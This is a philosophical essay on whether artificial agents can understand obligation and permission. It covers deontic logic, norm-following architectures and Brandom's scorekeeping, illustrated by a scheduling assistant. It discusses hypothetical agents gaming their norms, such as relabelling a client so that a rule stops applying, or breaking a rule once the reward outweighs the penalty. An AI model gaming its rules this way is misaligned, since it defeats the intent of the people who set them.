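# Whether artificial agents can understand obligation and permission, and whether such understanding comes in degrees

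## Obligation, permission, and the difference between obeying a rule and understanding it

Obligation, permission and prohibition are the main deontic concepts. They describe normative status, which is the standing of an act or agent under a norm. An act can be required, allowed or forbidden, and a person can be committed or entitled to something. Lawyers, moral philosophers and logicians have studied these statuses for centuries, and computer scientists now study them too, mostly to keep software within rules. A machine that complies with a rule may or may not understand that the rule binds it, and philosophers disagree about what that understanding would be.

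The running example is a scheduling assistant, a program that manages an office calendar. The firm that runs it has set three rules. The assistant must log every change it makes, it may move internal meetings, and it must not move a meeting with a client unless the client consents. The program might be a few hundred lines of hand-written code or run on a language model, which is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Developers usually train the model further to answer questions and carry out instructions, and they can connect it to other software so that some of the text it writes moves a meeting.

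### How the three statuses fit together

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with these notions, can start from obligation alone. It writes O(p) for "it is obligatory that p", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the traditional definitions of the other two:

- P(p) = ¬O(¬p): p is permissible when its opposite is not obligatory.
- F(p) = O(¬p): p is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory.

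Let c stand for "the assistant moves a client meeting without consent". Then F(c), which forbids the assistant to move the meeting without consent, is the same norm as O(¬c), which obliges it to leave the meeting where it is unless it has consent. One could equally start from permission and define obligation as O(p) = ¬P(¬p), which is why logicians call the two operators duals. An act is optional if it is neither obligatory nor forbidden. The firm's second rule presumably means that moving an internal meeting is optional, so the assistant may move it or leave it alone.

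On this scheme every act is obligatory, optional or forbidden, and never more than one of these, provided that obligations do not conflict. If O(p) and O(¬p) could both hold, p would be obligatory and forbidden at once. Standard deontic logic, the most studied system, rules this out by an axiom. (It also yields some notorious paradoxes, but the definitions are in wide use all the same.)

The pattern copies the logic of necessity, where "possible" means "not necessarily not". The usual semantics considers all the ways the world could be that are acceptable under the norms in force. Something is obligatory if it holds in all of them and permissible if it holds in at least one. But the analogy fails because whatever is necessary is true, whereas people often violate obligations. Someone who took "must not" to be a strong kind of "cannot" would have no use for the idea of a violation, and would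 miss what makes a prohibition a norm. If the firm's IT department withholds the access rights that the assistant would need to move client meetings, the assistant will never break the rule against moving them, but it doesn't need to understand prohibition to comply.

### Two kinds of "may"

Nobody has told the assistant whether it may change the colours of calendar entries. By the definition above it may, since nothing obliges it to leave them alone. Georg Henrik von Wright, the central early figure in modern deontic logic, first accepted that definition but later called it a serious error in *The Analysis of Norms*, part of his Gifford Lectures. He argued that nobody can list all possible acts. New kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change, and any authority will have never considered the status of many acts.

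He therefore distinguished two kinds of permission. An act is weakly permitted if nothing forbids it, as with recolouring entries. It is strongly permitted if it is also subject to a norm, which roughly means that the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. Moving internal meetings is permitted in this stronger sense.

Expressly permitting an action has a different effect from simply not prohibiting it. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) reports the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin's observation that once a higher authority has permitted something, a lower one can no longer prohibit it. So if the director has expressly allowed the assistant to move internal meetings, a team leader who bans such moves on Fridays has overstepped. The team leader can still ban recolouring, because nobody above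 has ruled on it. Von Wright also noted an odd consequence of treating permission as the mere absence of prohibition: agents are permitted to do whatever they cannot do, so a thermostat is permitted to move client meetings.

Von Wright distinguishes several degrees of strong permission. In the weakest, the authority only declares that it will tolerate the act. He calls the permission a right if the authority also forbids others to hinder the act, and a claim if it commands others to make the act possible. The firm would give the assistant a right in this sense by telling staff not to lock it out of their internal meetings, and a claim by ordering the IT department to provide access.

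Anyone who designs an agent also has to decide how to treat acts that no rule mentions. One option is "whatever is not forbidden is permitted". The converse, "whatever is not permitted is forbidden", is more cautious, but it has to cover only doing things, so that refraining is always allowed. Von Wright showed that the principle fails if it covers both doing a thing and refraining from it. If no rule permits the assistant either to recolour an entry or to leave it alone, both would be forbidden, which is a contradiction.

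Permission is thus the harder of the two notions, though it can look like merely the absence of prohibition. Pigozzi and van der Torre judge it less well understood than obligation. In *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2024) give a systematic formal analysis of weak and strong permission. *Overcoming von Wright's anxiety* (2024) addresses the worries that permission may reduce to obligation and that the permission operator alone cannot express a full permission in a social setting. An agent that handled "must" and "must not" perfectly but treated everything else as allowed would only partly understand "may".

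### Rules that make things count

The assistant's third rule mentions consent, so it is useless without another type of rule that defines consent. John Searle (2018), in *Constitutive Rules*, distinguishes regulative rules, which govern behaviour that exists anyway, from constitutive rules, which create the behaviour they govern. People would drive even without a rule to keep right, but chess would not exist without its rules. The two types also tend to differ in form. A regulative rule, in Placani's summary of Searle's earlier work, has the form "Do X" or "If C do X", while a constitutive rule has the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, moving one square counts as a legal move for the king in chess.

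Constitutive rules build on one another. In Searle's example, uttering certain words counts as making a promise, making certain promises counts as taking on a legal obligation, and taking on certain obligations counts as getting married. Similarly, in an office, typing "fine by me" in reply to an email counts as consenting, and consenting counts as lifting the prohibition on the move. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe a formal version in which counts-as rules first turn plain facts into institutional facts, and the obligations and permissions then apply to those institutional facts.

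A concept like consent also reduces the number of rules needed. Suppose a client can consent in four ways (by email, by phone, by accepting a new invitation, by a clause in the contract) and consent has three consequences. Linking each way directly to each consequence takes 4 × 3 = 12 rules, while linking them through the concept "consent" takes 4 + 3 = 7. Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that one long rule may sometimes replace all of these, but not when particular links have exceptions or come from different sources. They also give a real court case in which an intermediate concept resolves a conflict. A statute bans dogs from certain premises, while a higher principle protects blind people from having to give up their guide dogs. The judge may not rewrite the statute, but may conclude that "dog" in the statute does not include guide dogs, which removes the conflict.

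So understanding "must not move client meetings" depends in good part on knowing what its nouns cover. Frederick Schauer's *The Occasions of Law (and the Occasions of Interpretation)* (2018) sorts the difficulties that arise when people apply a rule, and each can arise with this one. "Client" may be vague, as it is for a firm still negotiating its contract. A clear term may become vague when something unforeseen happens, such as a client's scheduling program requesting the change. The facts may be missing because nobody can find the email in which the client agreed. And the rule may give a clear answer that nobody can accept, such as leaving a meeting in place when the client is in hospital and cannot be reached.

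### Conforming, following, understanding

A thermostat set to 19 degrees switches the heating on whenever the room gets colder than that. It conforms to a rule, meaning that it behaves as the rule says, whatever the cause. An agent follows a rule only if it behaves as the rule says because it represents or accepts the rule. *Constitutive Rules and Agency* draws the same distinction using chess, whose rules define a pattern of activity that people could produce unintentionally. Two toddlers might make a series of legal moves by luck, but they would be following the rules only if they produced the pattern intentionally.

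The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished obeying a rule, which others call "following" it, from conforming to it. *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954) uses this distinction to address a puzzle about learning to speak. The puzzle arises from the natural-seeming view that learning a language means learning to obey the rules for using its words. Obeying a rule involves using the language the rule is stated in, so on this view the learner would need a second language to learn the first, a third to learn the second, and so on without end. One way out is to say that the learner need only conform to the rules. A person can conform to "do A in circumstances C" without ever having thought that he is supposed to do A in C, and without having words for A or C.

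That stops the regress, but it makes speakers look rather like thermostats. Sellars wanted something in between, which he called pattern-governed behaviour. Such behaviour fits a pattern because training has reinforced what fits, not because the agent intends it to.

A dog whose owner scolded it whenever it climbed on the sofa now lies on the floor. The owner has a rule in mind and has trained the dog into a habit that matches it. If the dog climbs up as soon as the owner goes out, it has perhaps learned only that it gets scolded for climbing up in front of the owner, not that the sofa is off limits. If it stays down even when alone, it may grasp the rule or may only have a stronger habit, and we can't tell which just by seeing that it stays off the sofa. A language model whose developers have trained it to respect calendar rules seems, at first sight, closer to the dog than to the thermostat.

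A new employee on her first morning reads the sheet of rules, takes herself to be bound by them, and leaves client meetings alone for that reason. She is following the rule, but she may understand little of the status it confers. She may not know that the client can lift the prohibition and her own manager cannot. She may not see that if she moves a meeting by mistake, she owes the client an apology. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect when someone has broken another obligation. She may also not realise that a colleague who moves the meeting wrongs the client just as she would. After a few months she knows all this and can work out what to do in cases the sheet doesn't cover.

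Conforming, following and understanding do not form a simple progression, since an agent can understand a norm without conforming to it. The experienced employee can understand the prohibition thoroughly and still move the meeting to suit her lunch, while the thermostat conforms without understanding. Neither a clean record nor a violation is therefore good proof of whether an agent understands a norm.

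### Having the concept and using the word

Philosophers often frame the question in terms of possessing a concept, which means being able to have thoughts that involve it. Someone with the concept of a client can believe that a certain firm is a client, wonder whether it still is, and infer that its meetings need special care. Philosophers disagree about what this ability is. Some think it is just a set of skills at sorting cases and drawing inferences. Others think those skills are only signs of the ability, and that possessing the concept means having a mental state that is about the right thing.

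Correct use of a word is the usual evidence that someone has the concept, but it can mislead. A tourist with a phrasebook can say the right sentence at the right moment without knowing what it means. Less obviously, an employee might take "must not" to mean "will get punished for". If her managers catch every breach, she will use the phrase as everyone else in the office does. Her usage would differ only for a breach that nobody could discover, which she would call perfectly all right. Any finite run of correct use fits more than one concept, a point that philosophers have taken much further in discussing the rule-following problem.

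One reply is that the test was too narrow. If "use" includes everything the employee would say, infer and do, even in odd cases, there may be nothing more to understanding. Sellars held a view of this kind, explaining the meaning of an expression by the rule-governed moves it takes part in. Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what those moves are. The objection applies directly to machines. Even the thermostat produces regularities, so a defender of this view must explain what makes an output a move under a rule and not merely a regularity.

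### What "must not" would have to be for the assistant

Von Wright distinguished six components in any prescription. For the assistant's third rule, the content is moving a client meeting, the condition is that the client has not consented, the authority is the firm, the subject is the assistant, and the occasion is any time. The sixth component is the norm's character, which is whether the thing ought to, may or must not be done. A programmer can write the content and the condition in one line that stops the program from moving a client meeting when there is no consent on record. But the programmer would write the same line if the firm's instructions said "the assistant does not" instead of "the assistant must not", so the line leaves out the norm's character.

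Some systems represent norms explicitly. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) present LogiKEy, a framework for building systems in which one component proposes actions and a separate reasoner checks them, before they run, against norms that engineers have written in a deontic logic. The reasoner returns a verdict and an explanation. Such a system has symbols for obligation and prohibition, and with a suitable logic it can represent that a forbidden act has taken place and work out what obligations follow. Benzmüller and colleagues present this as a means of control and governance, and they warn that obligation, permission and prohibition are far more complex to handle than they first appear. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* uses stronger wording, describing deontic logic as appealing because it enables autonomous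 agents to "comprehend and reason about" their obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The philosophical dispute is largely about whether "comprehend" adds anything to "reason about" here.

When asked about the third rule, an assistant built on a language model can write a good paragraph on why the client's consent matters and what the firm would owe after a breach, though no engineer has programmed an operator for obligation into it. If it then moves the client's meeting without asking, the paragraph will seem to be weak evidence that it understands the rule. But even if it leaves the meeting alone, an observer still doesn't know whether it did so because it understood the rule or for some other reason.

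There are two questions here. Can a machine understand that something is required, allowed or forbidden? And can it understand this partly, as the employee seemed to on her first morning? The answers depend on what understanding a norm is, and there are four main accounts:

- Understanding a norm is using it correctly in reasoning and planning.
- Understanding a norm is taking part in a social practice whose members hold one another to commitments.
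- Understanding an obligation is responding to the reasons for it.
- Understanding a norm takes original intentionality, that is, states that are about something without borrowing their meaning from an interpreter, and machines have none.

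## The view that understanding a norm is using it correctly in reasoning and planning

Someone who understands the word "and" will infer "the office is open" from "the office is open and the phones work", and she will accept the longer sentence once she accepts both halves. It is hard to say what else there is to understand about "and". Functionalists about norms think "obligatory" is similar, though its role is much more complicated.

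Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causes, effects and interactions with other states make it the kind of state it is. On this view, an agent grasps "obligatory" if it has a state that plays the right part in inference, planning and detecting violations. The scheduling assistant should infer from "I must log every change" and "this is a change" that it must log this change and that it may do so, but not that it will. The rule about client meetings should lead it to reject some plans and add steps to others, such as asking the client first. If a client's meeting has been moved without consent, the assistant should recognize the violation and work out what to do.

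A norm differs from a belief in how an agent should respond when the facts conflict with it. If the assistant believes that a meeting is at three and finds it at four, it should give up the belief. But if it holds that the meeting must stay at three, it should keep the norm and try to correct the time.

A norm's role in reasoning and planning also includes what the agent would do in cases it has never encountered. Otherwise, a table listing the right answer to every request an office made last year would count as understanding the office's rules.

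This view has several strengths. It fits the cases of the thermostat, which has no state that plays the required role, and the new employee, who has a state that plays part of it. It also fits the experienced employee who moves a client's meeting to suit her lunch, because she still understands the rule she ignores. The view can apply to an agent whatever it is made of. As Hilary Putnam argued, different physical states can amount to the same mental state, as with pain in different species. People also judge a colleague's grasp of a rule by what she says, infers and does, because they have no other evidence. John Searle devised his Chinese room argument to show that handling symbols correctly isn't enough for understanding, but a functionalist can ask what is missing once a state plays the whole role.

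The main task for this view, then, is to specify the role a norm must play in reasoning and planning. Logicians made the best-known attempt to specify its role in inference, but their attempt did not handle violations correctly.

### Standard deontic logic and the broken rule

Standard deontic logic adds two axioms about obligation to ordinary propositional logic:

- K: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q))
- D: O(p) → ¬O(¬p)

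Standard deontic logic has a rule that anything provable is obligatory. Axiom K lets an agent draw conclusions inside the scope of "ought". If it ought to be that p implies q, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q. Axiom D rules out conflicting obligations.

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that this system cannot cope with contrary-to-duty obligations. His own example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbours, but the assistant will do just as well. Suppose the client has not consented. Let m stand for "the assistant moves the meeting" and n for "the assistant sends the client a notice of the change". Then consider four statements:

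1. O(¬m): it ought not to move the meeting.
2. O(¬m → ¬n): it ought to be that if it does not move the meeting, it sends no notice.
3. m → O(n): if it moves the meeting, it ought to send notice.
4. m: it moves the meeting.

There is nothing odd about these. A notice of change would only confuse a client whose meeting is where it always was, while a client whose meeting has moved had better hear about it. But the logic yields a contradiction in four steps:

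5. O(¬m) → O(¬n), from 2 by K.
6. O(¬n), from 1 and 5.
7. O(n), from 3 and 4.
8. ¬O(¬n), from 7 by D.

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned this way could also derive that it must delete the whole calendar. It would lose all guidance just when it has broken a rule and has to choose what to do next.

Writing statements 2 and 3 in the same form doesn't solve the problem. If statement 2 becomes ¬m → O(¬n), it follows from statement 4 alone, because a conditional with a false "if" part is automatically true. If statement 3 becomes O(m → n), it follows from statement 1 alone, and so does O(m → the assistant deletes the calendar). But the firm clearly meant its rule about notices as a separate instruction, and didn't mean to require any deletions.

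The underlying problem is that the usual semantics only sorts possible worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Every world in which the assistant moves the meeting is unacceptable, so the semantics has no means of preferring the worlds where it then sends a notice. Dyadic (two-place) deontic logics supply one. They write O(q | p) for "q is obligatory given p", and in the usual version they rank worlds from best to worst. O(q | p) holds if q is true in the best of the worlds where p is true. A ranking for the assistant might run as follows:

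- best: the meeting stays and the client gets no notice
- second: the meeting stays and the client gets a needless notice
- third: the meeting moves and the client gets a notice
- worst: the meeting moves and the client hears nothing

Now O(¬m), O(¬n | ¬m) and O(n | m) all hold, and they are consistent with m.

This leaves open what the assistant ought to do now. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, a doctoral thesis in computer science, sets out two ways to get from a conditional obligation to a plain one. Factual detachment requires only that the condition is true. Under this rule, the assistant ought to send notice because it has moved the meeting. Deontic detachment requires that the condition is itself obligatory. Under this rule, the assistant ought to send no notice because it ought to leave the meeting alone. Allowing both without restriction would bring back the contradiction.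 Olson chooses factual detachment, partly on psychological grounds. In one experiment, a picture of a library and the goal of visiting it activated norms such as keeping quiet, though nobody had any obligation to be in a library. A drawback of factual detachment is that an assistant that must confirm a meeting, and must book a room if it confirms, cannot conclude that it must book a room until it has confirmed.

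David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre developed input/output logic, a norm-based logic in which each norm is a pair of a condition and an instruction rather than a sentence that can be true or false. The assistant would store (always, don't move the meeting), (meeting not moved, don't send notice) and (meeting moved, send notice). When someone enters the fact that the meeting has moved, the system sets aside the instruction not to move it, which can no longer be carried out, and returns "send notice". The prohibition remains stored, so a program can compare it with the facts and record the breach.

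The paradox is useful to a functionalist. On the functionalist view, a program that handled K and D flawlessly would still lack the concept of obligation, because having that concept includes being able to think coherently about what follows a breach.

### Agents that plan with norms

An agent can infer what a norm requires without planning to do it. In *Cognitive and Social Action* (1995), Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi described how a norm can get from a society into an agent's plans. The agent forms a normative belief, which is a belief that agents of a certain kind have an obligation. If it also believes that it is an agent of that kind, it can form a normative goal, which is a goal it has because it believes the norm exists.

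Each of these links can fail separately. The assistant might believe that the rule binds human staff but not software. It might accept that the rule binds it but form no goal, or form the goal and then drop it for a more pressing one. The account also distinguishes an agent that leaves client meetings alone because of the norm from one that does so only to avoid a penalty, like the employee who took "must not" to mean "will get punished for".

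Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani and colleagues built BOID (2001), an architecture for handling conflicts between an agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each of these four components is a set of if-then rules. The program applies the rules in order of priority and adds each conclusion unless it contradicts one that the program already has. Suppose the director would like a client's slot. A desire rule yields "move the meeting" and an obligation rule yields "don't move it". A "social" agent applies obligations before desires, so "don't move it" is added first and blocks the move. A "selfish" agent applies desires first and moves the meeting. Both agents contain the same obligation, so an agent with this architecture can have a norm and violate it.

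It also exposes a weakness in simple versions of functionalism. In the bare architecture, obligation rules and desire rules have the same form and differ only in their label and priority. An engineer could swap the labels and adjust the priorities to match without changing the program's behavior. So nothing in the architecture makes one set of rules obligations and the other desires. The functionalist has to say that this role is not enough, and that a state represents an obligation only if it also has the right links to violation, repair and what the agent expects of others.

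Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) give a fuller list of requirements in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*. They define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others do too. Queuing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because people don't demand it of each other. On their definition, an agent represents a norm only if it knows both that people follow the instruction and that they demand it of one another. It complies with the norm only if it tries to follow the instruction for those reasons.

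Malle and colleagues then connect the three statuses to planning. A prescription creates a goal, with a priority that depends on how strongly the community demands the act. A permission affirms a goal that the agent already has. A prohibition stops the pursuit of a goal if some action or consequence along the way is forbidden. Checking every plan against every norm would take far too much computation, so they suggest that the agent rely mainly on the prescriptions for its current context, and ask a person when a goal isn't among those prescriptions. Context narrows the set considerably. When they asked people which prescriptions apply in everyday scenes, such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the answers applied to only one scene.

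They also propose a scale on which 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. This captures the difference between "it is frowned upon" and "it is forbidden", but it is less convincing for permission. If half the office thinks the assistant must recolour calendar entries and the other half thinks it must not, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone agreed that recolouring was optional. A confidence interval around the estimate, which Malle and colleagues describe as a way to include how prevalent a norm is, could distinguish the two cases. The scale also does not distinguish an act that nobody has forbidden from one that somebody has expressly allowed.

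Olson focuses on how an agent can work out people's norms from what they tell it. Suppose a client wrote last month, "Don't move our meetings", and writes today, "You may move Thursday's meeting". These conflict because Thursday's meeting is one of their meetings. Many existing systems resolve such conflicts by editing the stored norms and using ad hoc rules, such as preferring the more specific norm or the more recent one. Olson instead treats norms as defeasible, meaning that they hold unless something overrides them, and shows that both preferences follow from the logic. In this example, the agent may move Thursday's meeting but must leave the others alone.

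The theory also records who holds each norm. An agent can accept that "the client believes that moving the meeting is impermissible" without accepting that "moving the meeting is impermissible". In a demonstration, a program called SocialBot refuses to tell one person what another likes, because the second person believes that sharing this is impermissible. An agent that makes this distinction can describe a rule it rejects, as people who understand rules often do.

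### Why a penalty is not an obligation

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most numerical reward. Engineers who use this method don't usually write norms as logical formulas. The obvious way to teach such an agent a rule is to reduce its reward whenever it breaks the rule.

Suppose that moving the client's meeting without consent gains 10 for the office, because it frees a slot the director wants, and that the engineers set the penalty at 8. Moving it nets 10 − 8 = 2, compared with 0 for leaving it alone, so the assistant moves it. If the engineers raise the penalty to 12, moving the meeting nets 10 − 12 = −2, and the assistant leaves it alone. If the slot's value then rises to 15, moving the meeting nets 15 − 12 = 3, and the assistant moves it again. For any finite penalty, a large enough gain makes the violation worthwhile.

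In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) argues against treating violations as penalties mainly because, if rewards have no upper limit, nobody can guarantee that the agent won't find one large enough to outweigh the penalty. Alcaraz also points out that multiplying the reward by zero after a violation would backfire, because an agent facing a reward of −5 could raise it to 0 by breaking a rule, and a second violation would bring no further penalty.

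The size of the penalty is only part of the problem. Once the assistant has accepted a penalty of 12 to gain 15, the penalty leaves it with no further obligation. An agent that understood the rule would see that it still owes the client a notice and an apology, even if moving the meeting was the best thing to do overall. A penalty also hides the structure of a decision, since the agent sees only a total. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* makes the related point that agents that learn only which action to choose cannot represent a conflict between norms, so they cannot cite one to explain what they did.

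A functionalist can accept all of this. An agent that only weighs penalties differs from an agent that has an obligation in what it infers, how it plans and what it does after a breach. The penalty agent therefore has the wrong functional role, which is a reason to build an agent with a better one but doesn't show that functional roles are insufficient for understanding.

### Reasons that an obligation excludes

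In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered an account of what the better role might be. He argued that obligations, besides counting in favour of an action, give agents exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, an officer orders a soldier to take a tradesman's van, and a friend gives the soldier good arguments for disobeying. The soldier concedes that the friend may be right on the merits, but thinks that being under orders means it isn't for him to act on those arguments.

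On this account, the firm's rule gives the assistant a reason to leave the meeting alone and also excludes some reasons for moving it. Suppose the reason to leave it alone has a weight of 12, and the rule excludes colleagues' convenience but not anyone's safety. The assistant then ignores a convenience worth 50 but moves the meeting for a safety reason worth 20, since 20 is more than 12. No single penalty for moving the meeting gives both results, because it would have to be at least 50 to stop the move in the first case and less than 20 to allow it in the second.

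An engineer could set one penalty for moves that serve convenience and another for moves that serve safety. That would still be programming the exclusion, only in numerical form, and a functionalist would not object. Some critics of Raz, including Stephen Perry, have suggested that such second-order reasons may change the weight of other reasons instead of removing them. Even then, the agent has to treat considerations differently according to their kind, which it cannot do with a flat penalty.

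A simpler proposal is a hard constraint. The engineers delete the forbidden action from the list of options, so the assistant won't move the meeting whether the gain is 15 or 15 million. A large enough gain can no longer justify a violation, but the constraint creates other problems. The assistant leaves the meeting in place even when the client is in hospital and nobody can reach him. If two rules conflict so that every option breaks one of them, the assistant has no options left. It also needs no idea of a violation, much like the assistant without access rights to client meetings.

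A better approximation keeps two separate scores. Alcaraz takes this idea from Emery Neufeld's norm-guided reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns one estimate of the reward that an action will bring and another of the violations it will lead to. The agent first discards the actions whose expected violations exceed a threshold, then picks the most rewarding of the rest. Say the assistant has four options:

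| Option | Reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move the meeting without asking | 10 | 1 |
| Move it because this client usually agrees | 9 | 0.2 |
| Ask the client first | 6 | 0 |
| Leave the meeting alone | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, the assistant asks the client, and it would still ask if moving the meeting without asking were worth 10,000. If every option exceeds the threshold, it chooses the one with the fewest expected violations, so it can still act in a dilemma. But with a threshold of 0.2, it would move the meeting without asking and risk the client not agreeing. Alcaraz criticises the earlier design because the choice of threshold is arbitrary.

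The Pinocchio thesis combines this learner with a judge that decides when a violation has happened. The learner corresponds to Pinocchio, who will do anything for a reward, and the judge to Jiminy Cricket. The judge contains models of several stakeholders, each with its own arguments about when a norm applies. For example, one norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's model contains an argument that taxis are an exception unless they are off duty. The police's model contains an argument against that exception if there is a parking space nearby or the road is high-speed. The judge accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, rejects any they attack, and repeats this with the remaining arguments. So a working taxi may stop if there is no parking space nearby and the road is not high-speed. If there is a parking space, the prohibition applies, and the judge sends the learner a −1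 for stopping.

This is fairly close to Raz's view. The argument about whether the prohibition applies includes the considerations that the stakeholders recognise, but never the fare that the taxi would earn. For Raz, however, a strong enough reason outside the excluded range can justify breaking an obligation that still exists, whereas in the Pinocchio design an accepted exception means that no violation has occurred. If the client's stay in hospital is an exception, the assistant moves the meeting, the judge returns 0, and nothing in the system indicates that the client deserves an explanation, unless somebody has written a further norm to that effect.

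The thesis describes two further limits. The first is norm avoidance, where an agent games its norms much as other agents game their rewards. Some of the test settings cover an agent that itself brings about the condition that defeats a norm. An assistant that relabelled a client as a colleague, so that the rule no longer applied to the meeting, would be doing something similar. The second limit is that nobody can add a new norm after training, because the agent "would then not be able to understand what it ought to do". An employee who knows what "must not" means can learn a new prohibition from a single sentence. A learner that has to be retrained for each one has learned particular restrictions and not the general concept, even by the functionalist's own standard. The judge can handle new norms better because it works with them as symbols, but it doesn't choose actions. The whole system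 can't act on the new rule either, so a defender who credits the understanding to the whole system faces the same problem.

### The spirit of a norm

A competent agent also has to recognise when following a rule literally would be a mistake. Arnold and Scheutz (2023) argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that existing approaches to machine ethics have overlooked this. They describe a real case from Pittsburgh in which a delivery robot stopped in the middle of a kerb cut to wait for the traffic light and blocked a person in a wheelchair who was trying to cross the street. The norm requires waiting for the light, but what they call its spirit includes not obstructing someone whose only path is through the spot where one is waiting.

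The scheduling assistant could fail in the same way. If the client has not consented, it might keep a one-hour meeting at three o'clock, as the rule requires, but shorten it to five minutes.

Adding clauses to the rule helps only up to a point. If the firm bans shortening, the assistant could double-book the room instead. Arnold and Scheutz think that such qualifications may never capture the spirit of a norm, because the norm also has to apply to circumstances that nobody has foreseen. They criticise agents that learn from behaviour alone more strongly. An agent that sees people do something can't tell whether they have to do it or merely get the best result from it. If it never sees them do something, the act may be forbidden or just pointless. The people it observes may also be breaking a rule without getting caught. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* illustrates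 the difficulty with a hot day at the beach, where many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queuing follows a norm.

Collecting human ratings of the agent's behaviour doesn't obviously solve this. Arnold and Scheutz ask how many rated examples it would take to teach a machine "wait for your turn" or "show her some respect". When norms conflict, there is often no answer that all raters would accept as right, and people settle the matter by arguing about principles. This part of their case is weaker against today's language models than against the robots they mainly have in mind, because a language model also learns from a vast amount of text in which people explain, dispute and excuse their treatment of rules. Researchers would need to test whether it can use what it has learned in a case like the one in Pittsburgh.

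The functionalist replies that grasping the spirit of a norm is also something an agent does. An agent grasps it if it represents what the norm is for and uses that representation to decide how to apply the norm when circumstances change. The robot in Pittsburgh had a state that represented "don't cross yet" but presumably none that connected this with other people's need to get past. On this view, the robot lacked part of the functional role that counts as understanding the norm, and calling that part "spirit" is no reason to think it can't be engineered.

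Arnold and Scheutz don't really disagree with this. They propose that an agent should learn, in order, which situations belong to the same normative context, how to represent explicitly the norms that apply there, which consistent set of those norms to follow, and which permitted actions best achieve its goals. In 2023 they considered only the last of these problems solved. The first is hard because the situations may have no physical feature in common. For example, people ask for directions in hotel lobbies, in car parks and over the phone. Each step describes something for the agent to do, so the proposal is an attempt to specify the functional role. Their objection counts against particular designs, and against the view that a list of rules or a reward signal already amounts to understanding.

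A harder problem for the functionalist is how to represent a norm's purpose. If the engineers add the purpose as another rule, such as "respect the client's plans", an agent can also follow the letter of that rule but not its spirit, and a third rule to interpret the second would have the same problem. Wilfrid Sellars faced a similar regress about learning a language, and a similar answer is available here. At some point the agent must have a trained ability to see what matters that doesn't depend on consulting another rule. A functionalist can accept this ability as part of the role, but the role then becomes much harder to specify in advance, so it is harder to say that any actual machine fills the whole role.

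The role may also extend beyond the agent. Arnold and Scheutz hold that fulfilling a norm includes being open to challenge and correction by a wider community, since people often have to give reasons for how they applied a rule and revise them when others object. An assistant that shortened the client's meeting to five minutes would learn from the client that it had misread the rule. If that exchange is part of using the rule correctly, then even a complete description of the assistant's internal states would leave out part of what correct use involves.

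## The view that understanding a norm is taking part in holding one another to commitments

The client whose hour shrank to five minutes will probably complain, and someone will then have to defend the change or undo it. The American philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of meaning on such exchanges. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he adopted Sellars's view that meaning comes from rule-governed moves. He also explained what a move is, which Gauker finds missing in Sellars, by saying that it changes what somebody is committed or entitled to.

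Brandom's account is known as deontic scorekeeping because people who talk to one another keep track of these changes, much as players keep score in a game. A speaker who asserts something commits herself to it and to whatever follows from it, even if she hasn't noticed what follows. Others may ask what entitles her to the claim, and she then owes them a reason. Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other. People can still be committed to both, as when someone makes two appointments for the same time. In a later summary, Brandom (2018) describes understanding an utterance as knowing what the speaker has committed herself to, what would entitle her to it, and what is incompatible with it.

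What follows from a claim depends on what else one accepts. In one of Brandom's examples, "it's red" suggests that a raspberry is ripe but that a blackberry is unripe. A scorekeeper therefore has to remember other commitments as well as the latest claim.

### Keeping score in an office

Suppose the assistant shares an office chat with two colleagues, Mira and Jonas, and one of the firm's clients is called Halden. Four claims matter:

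- a: the assistant may move the Halden meeting to Thursday
- c: Halden has consented to the move
- r: Jonas will book the large room for Thursday
- n: Halden has refused the move

Under the firm's third rule, anyone committed to a is also committed to c, and c is incompatible with n. Here is the score as Jonas keeps it:

| Move | Assistant | Jonas | Mira |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes that it may move the meeting | Committed to a and c, entitled to both | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
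| Jonas answers that he will book the large room, then | No change | Committed to a, c and r, entitled to all three | Nothing yet |
| Mira objects that Halden refused this morning | Still committed to a and c, entitled to neither | Still committed to a, c and r, entitled to none | Committed to n, entitled to it |
| The assistant admits that it misread an email and takes its claim back | Committed to n, entitled to it | No change | No change |
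| Jonas agrees and cancels the room | No change | Committed to n, entitled to it | No change |

The assistant gives no reason for its first claim, but Jonas counts it as entitled anyway. Brandom thinks speakers usually get this benefit of the doubt until someone has grounds to object. If every claim needed another claim to back it, nobody could begin. Jonas's own entitlement then comes from the assistant, since he can refer anyone who asks about the room to what it wrote. When Mira objects, both therefore lose their entitlement at once but keep their commitments. When the assistant backs down, Jonas is still committed to booking a room for a meeting that won't take place, and he has to clear that up himself.

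A challenge can also fail. If the assistant had produced an email in which Halden changed its mind at noon, the assistant would have regained its entitlement, and Mira would have had to withdraw her challenge.

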